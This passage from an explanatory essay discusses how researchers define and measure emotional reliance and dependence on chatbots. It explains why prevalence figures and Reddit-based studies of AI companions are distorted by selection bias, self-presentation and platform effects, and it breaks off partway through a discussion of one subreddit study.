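# Measuring Emotional Reliance on Chatbots Without Relying on Forum Posts

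## What emotional reliance means and what there is to count

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT and its main rivals run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask them for computer code, recipes and help with homework. Some people also turn to them for comfort, advice about a marriage or a quarrel, or someone to talk to. A few apps, including Replika and Character.AI, exist largely to let people talk to a character who plays a friend, partner or therapist.

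Published estimates of emotional chatbot use differ widely. In one survey, about a third of UK adults reported using AI for emotional purposes, while one chatbot provider found that only 2.9% of the conversations in its logs were emotional. Both figures can be right, because the survey counted adults and the provider counted conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in a year. If 330 of them each have nine conversations about loneliness or a break-up, then 33% of the people have used the chatbot emotionally, but only 2,970 of the 100,000 conversations, just under 3%, were emotional.

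### Use, reliance and dependence

Emotional use, which some researchers call affective use, means using a chatbot for support, personal advice, comfort or company. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to her sister, and feels calmer afterwards, has used it emotionally, even if she does so only once that year.

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot repeatedly to meet emotional needs, whether or not this causes harm. A nurse who talks over every night shift with a chatbot before going to sleep relies on it emotionally in this sense, even if he rings a friend or just goes to bed when the service is down.

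Emotional dependence is reliance with signs of harm, such as loss of control over use or distress when the chatbot is unavailable. A student who has deleted and reinstalled a companion app four times and panics during an outage shows both signs.

The nurse and the student might send the same number of messages, so counting messages cannot distinguish them. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that among older people, similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role for the chatbot in managing emotions.

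In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 peer-reviewed publications and found that researchers studied much the same uses of chatbots under the terms trust, reliance, attachment, companionship, problematic use and dependence, although these terms refer to different processes. Interpreting a figure for "dependence" therefore requires checking the questions or labels behind it.

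### How researchers turn the words into questions and labels

Psychologists usually measure dependence with a scale, a list of statements that people rate for agreement, and then add up or average the ratings. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) gave items from several scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. The emotional dependence items include "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" and a statement that the person could not bear to lose access. Another describes an unbearable emptiness when a chatbot "distances itself from me", which reads like a question about a romantic partner. The problematic use items, taken from a scale for ChatGPT users, concern behaviour more than feeling. They include lingering thoughts about chatbots, opening one unintentionally, losing sleep, and hiding the extent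 of use from family or friends.

The questionnaire also had an item about turning to chatbots to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who agrees with that statement and rejects all the others has reported only emotional use, yet still gets a higher score. This is a general weakness of the instruments. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers either adapt scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction or write their own. Scales that list addiction symptoms such as craving and withdrawal may confuse emotional dependence with a practical need for the tool. Scales of closeness to the chatbot measure strong feeling but not dependence.

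The 15-item AI Attachment Scale is a closeness measure. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed it over five studies with 1,259 participants. Its three parts are emotional closeness, social substitution (talking to AI in place of people) and normative regard (respect or moral consideration for the AI). *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial that describes the scale, argues that a strong bond can be good for a person and that the concern is repeated, harmful difficulty adapting when the bond changes.

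Researchers who have conversations to work from can label what people type instead of asking them questions. The most detailed scheme of this sort is in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which defines emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for comfort and for help managing their feelings. The paper does not treat this reliance as a problem in itself. Research on decision aids has a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether a person accepted output that was wrong. Comfort has no wrong answer to check against, and a limit on quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define overreliance by the quality of the reliance, as reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, for instance when a person cannot disengage or hands important judgments to the chatbot.

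To make that observable, they searched the literature, kept 44 publications out of roughly 600 candidates, and identified 14 behaviours that an annotator can spot in a single message. The milder ones include telling the chatbot about one's parents' fights ("share private life") and calling it a friend ("genuine companion"). The more serious ones include claiming that no human understands as well as the chatbot does, fearing its loss after an update, and returning repeatedly despite attempts to stop. A separate list of 35 harms covers consequences such as distress, loss of autonomy or damage to other relationships. Annotators could apply a harm label only where the conversation linked the harm to the chatbot, so a user who arrives already miserable about a divorce does not count as harmed.

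The scheme's best feature is that it separates behaviour from harm, which leaves open whether one leads to the other. Its names need care, though, because the label "emotional dependence to AI" applies to anyone who seeks comfort from the chatbot or reports relief from it, which is emotional use in the sense above. Several of the 14 "overreliance-related" behaviours, taken individually, are also things that people do with any confidant. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

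### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether the harmful end of this range should be called addiction, or even attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical narrative review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which weighs 12 studies of people's ties to robots and chatbots without pooling their numbers. The reviewers accept that these ties can mean a great deal to people, but conclude that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that involvement spans a wide spectrum.

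"Attachment" here has a stricter meaning than fondness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companion chatbots change or disappear, uses attachment theory, which describes an innate search for closeness to a figure who offers a secure base and a safe haven in distress. Enjoying a nightly chat is not enough to meet that definition. The review concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

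*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questioned the construct of "ChatGPT addiction" because there was too little evidence of people suffering negative consequences or losing the ability to function. Without such evidence, a symptom checklist borrowed from drug use or gambling can classify an ordinary habit as an illness. Yan's appraisal of 22 empirical studies also supports the sceptics, since 16 offered only weaker evidence and six offered moderate evidence.

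Other researchers describe experiences that the sceptics' standard of proof leaves out. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that when Replika removed its erotic role-play, users on a Reddit forum described grief, anger and a sense of loss. The review likens these reactions to withdrawal, though nobody could diagnose them as such. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, describes work on the feeling of "incompleteness" that some users have when they cannot reach an AI system. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the University of British Columbia's account of its own study, goes further. It describes addictive patterns that affect people's daily lives and attributes them partly to chatbot design. Much of this evidence comes from people who chose to post about their experience, so it shows that severe cases exist but gives almost no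 indication of how common they are.

Of the 290 young adults Milton and colleagues questioned, 74 (25.5%) agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on AI chatbots. But those 74 mostly disagreed with the statements on the dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 on a five-point scale, the lowest possible and the same as the median among the other participants.

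Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss what dependence is like for the people who live with it. That may be so, but their questionnaire respondents mostly described something other than an emotional tie. They wrote about constant use, saved time, and handing over coursework and decisions, and only five of the 74 gave reasons to do with companionship. A minority did describe emotional reliance. One, for example, felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. This doesn't fully explain the mismatch between the scales and people's own descriptions, because the self-described dependents also tended to reject the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". The questionnaire's wording may be part of the reason. To avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad, it used the example of people who are "dependent" on their glasses, and a person can need glasses without needing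 them too much.

A researcher can count people who report failed attempts to cut down or distress during outages without settling the dispute over whether they have a disorder, but she cannot call the result a number of addicts. She also cannot turn an average score into a percentage of people who are dependent, because somebody must first justify the score at which dependence begins. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* explicitly rules out reading its composite score as a diagnosis, a clinical threshold or a prevalence estimate.

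### Five choices that fix a figure

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that shows a behaviour in a stated period. Researchers often calculate the same kind of share for conversations or messages. In every case, the figure's meaning depends on the choice of behaviour, threshold, unit, population and period.

The behaviour has to be defined first because a small change of wording can change the result a lot. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The second figure is more than twice the first, but because it includes advice, it may count questions with little emotional content, such as how to handle a difficult boss.

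The threshold and the unit of counting matter just as much. Nguyen and colleagues labelled 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. All the figures below come from those conversations, so only the threshold and the unit change between them.

| What counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 14 behaviours | Conversations | 63.2% |
| Any of the 14 behaviours | User messages | 9.8% |
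| Seeking comfort or support from the chatbot | Conversations | 14.0% |
| A visible harm with a link to the chatbot | Conversations | 10.5% |
| Fear or grief about losing the chatbot or about changes to it | Conversations | 1.8% |
| Repeated return despite attempts to stop | Conversations | 0.9% |

A writer could accurately quote either 63% or 1% from this table. The 63% comes mostly from the mildest behaviours, since 58 of the 72 conversations behind it include the "genuine companion" label. The smallest figures are probably too low, because a person who keeps failing to quit may never mention it to the chatbot. Human annotators also struggled to identify repeated return. They agreed on it less than on any other behaviour, scoring 0.53 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

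The choice of unit also hides how unevenly people behave. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all labelled messages, so counting messages mostly describes a handful of very intense users. Counting conversations gives a single mild remark the same weight as 294 labelled messages from one person. Measuring how many people rely on chatbots requires counting people, and a log can't provide that count if it doesn't link each person's accounts and sessions.

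The population is the group a percentage describes, and readers often mistake it for a larger one. "Adults", "adults who use chatbots" and "adults who use companion apps" give three different denominators. If 10% of chatbot users seek emotional support and half of all adults use chatbots, the share among all adults is 5%. Milton and colleagues included only people who used a chatbot at least weekly, so their 25.5% could not describe young adults in general even with an otherwise perfect sample.

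When reporting a count, writers most often leave out the period it covers. Suppose that 1% of adults confide in a chatbot in any given week. If they are the same people every week, 1% of adults do so over the year. If instead every adult has an independent 1% chance each week, the share who do it at least once in the year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Real behaviour lies somewhere between, and we can't tell where from a weekly figure. Measuring reliance also requires a window long enough to show repetition. Among the donors to Nguyen and colleagues' data whose files had usable dates, the median chat history spanned a tenth of a day.

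### Why a larger sample does not cure bias

Once these choices are settled, an estimate can still be wrong in two ways. The first is random error, which arises because another sample of the same size would have contained slightly different people. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, the typical size of this error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the true share is 10%, 95% of samples of 1,000 people give an estimate within about 1.9 percentage points of it. With 100,000 people, the range narrows to about 0.2 percentage points.

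Bias is an error that pushes every sample in the same direction. Selection bias, the kind that matters most here, arises when the people observed differ from the people the figure is about. Suppose emotional users, who make up 10% of the same population, are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about AI companionship. In every 1,000 people, the 100 emotional users would then give as many responses as 300 others, so the expected result is 300/(300 + 900), or 25%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 narrows the margin of error from 2.7 points to 0.3, but the expected result is still 25%.

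The larger sample is more misleading in one respect, because its narrow margin of error makes the estimate look accurate when it is still 15 points too high. Bringing the estimate down towards 10% requires either knowing who was likely to answer or choosing whom to ask in a better way.

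## How forum posts distort the picture in health research

Researchers who collect forum posts cannot choose who posts and usually do not know who was likely to post. Health researchers faced this problem long before chatbots, because people with depression, cancer or a smoking habit have discussed their health online for decades. A few researchers checked their online findings against diagnoses, symptom reports or random samples of the public, so we have some measurements of the error.

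Error in forum posts has three sources. Selection bias comes from who chooses to post. Self-presentation means that people shape what they say about themselves to suit an audience. Platform effects are patterns that a site's rules, ranking or tools produce, regardless of what is happening in its users' lives.

### From the population to the posts

To appear in a forum dataset, a person has to use the site, join the relevant community and post. People with a problem often have more reason to take each step than people without it.

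A short calculation shows how much that matters. Let *p* be the share of a population with some condition, *a* the share of those people who post, and *b* the share of everybody else who post in the same place. In a population of *N* people, *Npa* posters have the condition and *N*(1 − *p*)*b* posters don't. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

odds among posters = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*

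The first fraction is the true odds, the number of people with the condition for each person without it. The second is the ratio of the two groups' posting rates. *N* cancels out, so a bigger forum is no more accurate than a smaller one.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are emotionally dependent on it, and 5% of the dependent users post about the chatbot on a forum, compared with 0.1% of the other users. Out of 100,000 users, 100 of the 2,000 dependent users would post, as would 98 of the other 98,000. About half of the posters would be dependent, which is about 25 times the share among all users.

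Modest differences at each step can produce the 50-fold difference in posting rates here. If dependent users are twice as likely as other users to visit the site, five times as likely to join the community, and five times as likely to post once they have joined, they are 50 times as likely to post overall.

To estimate how many chatbot users are dependent from forum posts, researchers need to know how much more likely dependent users are to post than other users, and the posts alone can't tell them. If half of a forum's posters are dependent, the true share among all users is about 2% if dependent users are 50 times as likely to post, 9% if they are 10 times as likely, and 33% if they are twice as likely.

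Roystonn, Vaingankar and colleagues (2020) used a national survey of 6,110 adults in Singapore, drawn at random from a government register, in *The Public Health Impact and Policy Implications of Online Support Group Use*. About 1% had ever used an online group or chat room for help with their emotions or nerves. The share was 4.3% among people with a mental disorder, which implies a little under 0.5% among everyone else. About one adult in seven in Singapore has had such a disorder, but people with one made up 58% of group users.

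The survey found only 53 group users, so the ratio is imprecise. It also counted everyone who had used a group, including people who only read, so it does not measure the further selection that occurs because only some members post.

Forum users can resemble other patients demographically and still differ in how ill they are. In *Sample Bias in Web-Based Patient-Generated Health Data of Dutch Patients*, Dirkson, den Hollander and colleagues (2022) surveyed 328 people from the national cancer registry who had been diagnosed with a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The 46 who used a forum for that cancer did not differ significantly from the 273 who didn't in age, sex or socioeconomic status. But 48% of the forum users were receiving palliative treatment for cancer that could no longer be cured, compared with 15% of the others.

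The patients' reasons for visiting or avoiding forums help explain the gap, since people whose illness is giving them no trouble have little reason to visit. Forum users most often visited because they had a question about their illness or had heard something new about it, and 31% visited when they noticed new symptoms. The most common reason for staying away was feeling no need to talk to other patients online.

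In other communities, the demographics do differ. *Comparing Survivors of Cancer in Population-Based Samples* (van Eenbergen, Vromans and colleagues, 2022) compared 214 members of a Dutch online cancer community with 233 internet users from the cancer registry. The community members were younger and had been through more treatment, and 50% had a college or university education, compared with 32% of the registry group. Even among the community members, only 16% had written in a blog or discussion group.

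Most members of health forums never post. In *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, van Mierlo (2014) found that only 19% of the 63,990 registered members of four forums for drinking, depression, panic and smoking had ever posted. The most active 1%, 641 people, wrote 74% of the posts. The pattern is common, though its strength varies. According to *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users*, 60–70% of registered users in two British lung-disease communities never posted. In two smoking-cessation programmes described in *Superusers in Social Networks for Smoking Cessation*, about 1% of registrants or fewer wrote 35% of the posts in one and 46% in the other.

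Anyone who counts posts instead of people therefore also has to multiply by the ratio of posts per poster. In the example above, if each dependent poster writes four posts and each of the others writes one, dependent posters write 80% of the posts.

The evidence is mixed on whether people in the worst state write the most. Van Mierlo cites a conference presentation on the panic forum, which reported that people with more intense symptoms used the support group more. Dirkson and colleagues cite a study of communities for breast cancer, arthritis and fibromyalgia in which active posters reported better mental well-being than silent readers. A forum can attract sicker people while most of its posts come from those who are coping. Without outside data, a researcher may not even know the direction of the bias.

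### Writing for an audience

Even if everyone with a condition posted, the posts would still be accounts written for readers. Much of this research uses posts from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic communities called subreddits, where members can use invented names and vote posts up or down.

People are more open when they post under invented names. *Experiences of Mental Distress during COVID-19* attributes the frankness of Reddit's mental health communities to anonymity and shared experience, which make it easier to raise stigmatised problems there than face to face. Survey respondents may shade their answers to look better. A forum user may therefore admit something she would hide from an interviewer.

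The audience, however, biases posts in other directions. *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* (Chan, Fung and colleagues, 2025) notes that votes determine how visible a post is, and cites work showing that people share content more when it provokes strong emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Members who have seen which stories do well have a reason to write similar ones. *User-Generated Online Health Content* mentions a suggestion that people are more motivated to write when nobody else has described their experience, which would favour unusual cases. Community norms also matter, since a forum for people trying to quit something rewards stories of struggle and recovery, and someone who stopped easily has less to write about.

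*Social Data* (2019), a review of biases in online data, describes a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what the researcher thinks it does. Its example is a researcher who tracks self-esteem through the words in people's posts. The words may reflect self-esteem, but they may also reflect what the community expects or what the site's features encourage.

Researchers can find out how posts distort the picture by comparing them with what was actually happening to the people who wrote them. Daughton (2020) did this for colds and flu in *Comparison of Social Media, Syndromic Surveillance, and Microbiologic Acute Respiratory Infection Data*. Volunteers in the American project GoViral reported their symptoms in online surveys, and some also shared their Twitter accounts. Daughton kept the 81 who had public tweets and had sent in at least one survey with symptoms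 and one without.

These people wrote 51,141 tweets during the study. A search for words such as "flu", "fever" and the names of cold medicines found 436 of them. The researchers read those and judged that only 26 were real reports of a cold or flu-like illness. Two of the 26 came within a week of a survey in which the same person reported symptoms.

The search returned about 17 tweets for each report of illness, and nearly all of the illness went unreported, since all 81 people had been ill at least once. A statistical model based on the topics of a person's tweets did no better than chance at telling when that person had symptoms. The volunteers tweeted more about science and health than a random sample of Twitter users did, so one might have expected them to mention being ill more often.

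This comparison has limits. Participants returned about four surveys each, so some of the other 24 tweets may describe illnesses that no survey recorded. Someone in distress about a serious problem also has far more reason to post on a forum devoted to it than someone with a cold has to tweet. But the study does show that a lack of posts about illness is weak evidence that a person is healthy.

Conversely, people who write about a condition may not resemble the people who have it. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. Researchers who want to recognise an illness from people's language need examples of people who have it. Medical records are hard to get, so they often use an online sign instead. The team tried three signs: following a support organisation's Twitter account, stating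 a diagnosis in a tweet, and stating a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets. The psychiatrists accepted 153 of 635 stated diagnoses and rated the rest as noise or uncertain, so some of the rest may have been genuine.

For each sign, the team trained a model to tell the labelled users from other Twitter users. They then tested the models on Facebook or Twitter archives donated by 20 patients with schizophrenia and nine healthy volunteers. The team knew each person's condition from clinical assessment. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

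| Source of the schizophrenia label | Labelled users in training | AUC on users labelled the same way | AUC on clinically assessed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Stating a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Stating a diagnosis that psychiatrists accepted | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model with the most training data and the best score on the kind of user it was trained on did worst on patients. It had learned to rely on phrases such as "mental health" and "stigma", which are common among people who talk about the illness, including campaigners, clinicians and relatives. It classified a healthy volunteer as ill partly because the volunteer had joked about being "mentally ill". Another model classified a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies as healthy.

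The test group had only 29 people, so the individual scores are rough. The first three models were also trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts from patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. The fourth model had an advantage because it was trained on the same mixture it was tested on. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language on the two sites was similar overall, but some of the drop may still come from the change of site. The experiment also can't separate the effects of self-presentation and selection, because people who announce a diagnosis in public may differ from other patients in many ways besides what they choose to say.

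Emotional dependence raises the same difficulty. A forum member who writes "I'm addicted to my chatbot" is labeling himself. In Milton and colleagues' questionnaire, most of the young adults who called themselves dependent rejected the statements meant to measure dependence.

### What the site adds and removes

Researchers see only the posts that the site's moderators, software and archives have let through. In van Mierlo's four forums, paid moderators reviewed all 578,349 posts and removed any that broke the programme's rules or did not deal with changing behaviour. Someone who wrote that he enjoyed drinking and had no plans to stop would probably not be in that dataset. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each subreddit under its own rules, so two subreddits on the same subject can contain different posts because their rules differ. If a subreddit bans someone, its data will also lack anything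 that person would have posted there later.

Votes determine which forum posts people see, and they also bias research that samples the most popular posts, because those are the posts readers liked. Collecting every post avoids this bias, but votes will still have affected what people chose to write.

According to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, about 25% of the comments in its data come from accounts that their owners have since deleted. The text of these comments can survive without the author's name, so nobody can tell whether ten comments came from one person or ten. This matters a good deal for measuring emotional reliance, which by definition involves repetition.

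Archives of forum posts can also be incomplete. Much Reddit research uses a collection that Jason Baumgartner released in 2015 and that was supposed to contain every public comment. Reddit numbers its posts and comments in sequence, so a missing number suggests a missing item. Gaffney and Matias (2018) used this numbering to check the collection in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*. Up to February 2016, they counted at most 943,755 missing comments (0.043% of the total) and 1,539,583 missing submissions, the posts that start a discussion (0.65%).

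These percentages are small, and *The anatomy of Reddit* concludes that large studies can safely ignore them. It also suggests that some of the missing ID numbers may never have been assigned to a comment or submission. Gaffney and Matias answer the second point well. When Baumgartner requested a large set of missing items from Reddit again, he recovered about 15% of the comments and 47% of the submissions.

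Whether the gaps are harmless depends on the research question. They cluster in time, with a spike during a 2015 protest in which many communities made themselves private, but larger communities do not lose a larger share of their content. The more a person posts, the more likely it is that some of their history is missing. The average user in Gaffney and Matias's sample had written about 97 comments. With a 0.043% chance that any one comment is missing, that user has roughly a 4% chance of missing at least one. For about 2% of users, the chance was 50% or more. Gaffney and Matias therefore rate the risk as highest for studies of individual histories, moderate for counts of posts, and lowest for training language software. A study of how often people try to quit a chatbot and return would be in the highest-risk group, and its data would be least reliable for the people who post most.

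A keyword search then determines which of the remaining posts enter the study. Chan and colleagues collected posts from 2019 that contained phrases such as "get tested" and "get checked", narrowed them down mainly to health-related subreddits and sorted 78,980 of them by topic. Sexually transmitted infections were among the most frequent topics, at 7.4%. The phrase "get tested" favors posts about these infections, so the figure reflects the search terms at least as much as Reddit users' health worries.

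Searches also miss relevant posts and pick up irrelevant ones. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* used search patterns that require an explicit mention of a diagnosis, because "I am depressed" does not necessarily refer to one. These patterns are precise, but they miss people who word it differently, such as someone who complains that depression makes mornings difficult and mentions the diagnosis only in brackets at the end. But a looser filter lets in irrelevant posts. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes an earlier method whose relevance filter let through almost every tweet, and whose symptom detector then found signs of depression in sports banter with high confidence. The same software had scored about 0.9 out of 1 when its developers tested it on data similar to its training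 data.

Finally, researchers can't assume that each post comes from a different, real person. One operator can run many accounts, and language models can now write convincing first-person stories about anything, including a broken attachment to a language model. Daughton and Ernala avoided this problem by starting with people rather than posts, then asking for their accounts.

### What the usual repairs leave behind

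Researchers know about most of these problems and most often try to correct for them with demographic weighting. If women are 30% of a forum's posters but half of the population, each woman's post counts for more and each man's for less. This works only if, within each demographic group, posters resemble the people who don't post.

In the example of the chatbot users, suppose that 2% of both younger and older users are dependent, and that in both groups dependent users are 50 times as likely to post. Half of the posters in each age group will then be dependent, so no weighting by age can bring the total below half. Dirkson and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their forum users already matched other patients on age, sex and socioeconomic status, so weighting on those would barely have changed the 48% in palliative treatment. Roystonn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education, income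 and other characteristics, and the odds of using an online group were still 6.8 times as high for people with a mental disorder.

Weighting by treatment phase would help with the Dutch patients because a cancer registry can supply the true proportion in each phase. The equivalent for emotional dependence would be to weight by dependence, but its true distribution is what the researcher is trying to find out.

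Researchers who study forum posts often don't know the writers' demographics. *Applying the Health Belief Model to Characterize Racial/Ethnic Differences in Digital Conversations* analysed millions of online conversations about depression, but software could determine the writer's race or ethnicity in only 62% of the pre-pandemic ones. Other researchers use software to guess age and sex from writing style, which adds another source of error.

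Adding more subreddits helps dilute the influence of any one community's norms and rules. It may also reduce selection, because a general forum doesn't require people to seek out a community about their problem. But it doesn't remove the difference between people who post and people who don't. If dependent users in the chatbot example posted at 10 times the rate of other users instead of 50 times, their share of posters would fall from about half to 17%, which is still more than eight times the true share. Wider searches also bring in more irrelevant posts, which means more work for the kind of filter that misclassified sports banter as depression.

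A control community can show whether a pattern is specific to the group under study. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists the lack of a proper control group among the common weaknesses of research in this area. If members of a companion-chatbot forum mention loneliness twice as often as members of a gaming forum, that suggests a real difference between the two groups of posters. But both groups chose to post, so the comparison cannot show how common loneliness is among chatbot users in general.

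The choice of control users can also make a method look better than it is. Ernala and colleagues matched their control users on activity, followers and language, but left out anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. This exclusion makes the two groups easier to tell apart than patients and healthy people are in real life. Even with the matching, the models failed on patients.

One correction addresses selection directly by measuring the ratio of posting rates in a representative survey and dividing by it. If half of a support group's members have a disorder and the odds ratio from Singapore applies, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 25%, because the ratio's 95% confidence interval ran from 3.0 to 15.4. And to measure the ratio, a survey must first identify which respondents have the disorder, so it will already have produced the prevalence figure.

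### Where forum data earn their place

Forum posts are still useful, and they are sometimes the only source that is candid, fast or specific enough. Surveys have sampling problems too. Roystonn and colleagues' survey excluded people in hospitals and other institutions, and Dirkson and colleagues' survey excluded patients who were too ill. People who join survey panels are also self-selected.

Forums can also provide thousands of accounts from people whom a general survey rarely reaches. Roystonn and colleagues conducted 6,110 interviews, each lasting up to two hours, and found 53 users of online support groups. The larger numbers are very useful for studying a rare cancer, whose patients live far apart and may never meet in person. Dirkson and colleagues recommend forums as a source of reports on drug side effects, and note that the shortage of cured patients there hardly matters because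 those patients are not taking the drugs. By the same reasoning, a forum is a good place to learn that some people grieve when a chatbot changes, and how they describe that grief.

Posts are also available immediately, which makes them attractive for following change over time. Cohrdes, Yenikent and colleagues (2021), in *Indications of Depressive Symptoms During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Germany*, tracked the same five symptoms in a national health survey of 9,011 people and in 88,900 tweets from the first seven months of 2020. For three symptoms, including fatigue, changes in the tweets closely matched changes in the survey, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.93. However, after the government relaxed its ban on social contact, depressed mood and loss of interest kept rising on Twitter but not in the survey.

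The levels were not comparable. Fatigue affected 52% of survey respondents and appeared in 35% of the tweets, but the team had collected only tweets that mentioned a symptom, so the 35% is a share of symptom tweets, not of people. The two groups also differed in sex and age. The software estimated that women wrote 84% of the tweets and people aged 18 to 24 wrote 58%, but these groups made up 52% and 8% of survey respondents.

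A trend in posts reflects a trend in the population only if the groups being compared keep posting at the same rates relative to each other. If 2% of chatbot users are dependent throughout, but a news story makes them 75 times as likely to post as other users, up from 50 times, their share of posters rises from about 50% to 60%. *Natural Language Processing Reveals Vulnerable Mental Health Support Groups*, which followed Reddit communities into the pandemic, acknowledges that people whose mental health was stable may have stopped posting in order to cope, or that people whose mental health was changing may have done so. These two possibilities would distort the trend in opposite directions.

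Astral Codex Ten's *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (2022) accepts that selection bias is "disastrous" for a poll or census but argues that self-selected samples are often tolerable for testing whether two things are correlated. Psychologists have long tested for such correlations on their own students, who are not representative of the general population.

The posting-rate rule shows when this defence holds. Suppose that 0.1% of people who are neither lonely nor emotionally dependent post on a forum, 1% of people with only one of these problems do, and 10% of people with both do. Each problem then multiplies the posting rate by ten, and the odds ratio between loneliness and dependence is the same among posters as in the population. If only 2% of people with both problems post, the odds ratio among posters falls to a fifth of its true value. An odds ratio of 3 in the population would then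 appear as 0.6 on the forum, where lonely people would seem less likely than others to be dependent.

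## What forum studies of AI companions can and cannot show

Several research teams have collected Reddit posts about AI companions and counted what people wrote in them. The results are percentages of posts, but some papers describe them as percentages of users, which makes them look like prevalence figures.

### Posts counted as people

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit with more than 27,000 members for people in relationships with chatbots. The posts were written between December 2024 and August 2025, and all were top-ranked, because Reddit's data service gave the team no others. The team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to fill in 19 labels for each post, for things such as the benefits and harms the writer mentioned.

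The model labelled 9.5% of the posts, about 143, as mentioning emotional dependency or addiction, and found no mention of harm in 71.0%. The largest group of posts, about a fifth, consisted of couple pictures and similar images. Someone who shares a picture of herself on holiday with her companion hasn't said whether the relationship has harmed her. The paper's overview nevertheless counts posts that don't mention harm as reports of no harm, and some of its other figures have similar problems.

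| Share of all posts | Wording in the paper's overview | What the posts contained |
|---|---|---|
| 71.0% | "report no negative effects" | No mention of harm |
| 72.1% | "users are single" | The writer was single or mentioned no human partner |
| 29.9% | "the majority of users" had relationships of over six months | A mention of more than six months' use |
| 25.4% | "clear net life benefits" | A clear benefit, though only 30.7% of posts dealt with the question |

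The subreddit's posts may underrepresent harm, which could partly explain why the last row looks so favourable beside the 3.0% of posts that described clear net harm. Moderators run the subreddit as a supportive space, its members vote on which posts rank highly, and people whose AI relationships went badly may have left. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

The 9.5% figure may be too low for the subreddit's members, since people proudly announcing an engagement are unlikely to admit to dependence in the same post. It is probably much too high for chatbot users in general, since people join this subreddit because of an AI relationship. As with any forum figure, the posts alone don't contain enough information to correct it.

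The labels are also shaky. The team repeated the labelling with a second model, GPT-5-nano. On questions that allowed several answers, such as which harms a post mentioned, the two models shared on average only about half (0.51) of the labels that either one chose.

Self-presentation affects the results too. The paper concludes that AI companionship rarely begins on purpose, because 10.2% of posts described a relationship that developed unintentionally and 6.5% described a deliberate search for one. The other 83% didn't explain how the relationship began. The paper also observes that new members follow a recognisable script when they introduce themselves, stressing that they never went looking for an AI partner, so the 10.2% may partly reflect how members like to tell the story.

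A study's choice of forums can determine its results. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Their most common group of themes was difficulty with self-regulation, including addiction and relapse, as one would expect when one of the two forums is called ChatbotAddiction. The percentages are also based on fewer than half of the collected posts. The 176 posts about addiction and dependency are reported as 14.85% of the total, which implies a total of about 1,185.

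### What the search terms let in

Posts in a companion community can be about other topics, and *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) measured how many were about companionship. Fabes searched eleven subreddits for 21 words and phrases, including "soulmate", "my Replika" and "can't live without", and took at most 100 posts for each phrase in each subreddit. After he removed two official company forums and merged two similar communities, he had 5,504 posts from eight communities. Three language models from different companies coded every post, and he used the majority answer.

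Only 2,500 posts (45%) concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, and it was the main topic in 970 of them (18% of all posts). The other 3,004 posts were about other people's bots or bots in general, most often about technical matters.

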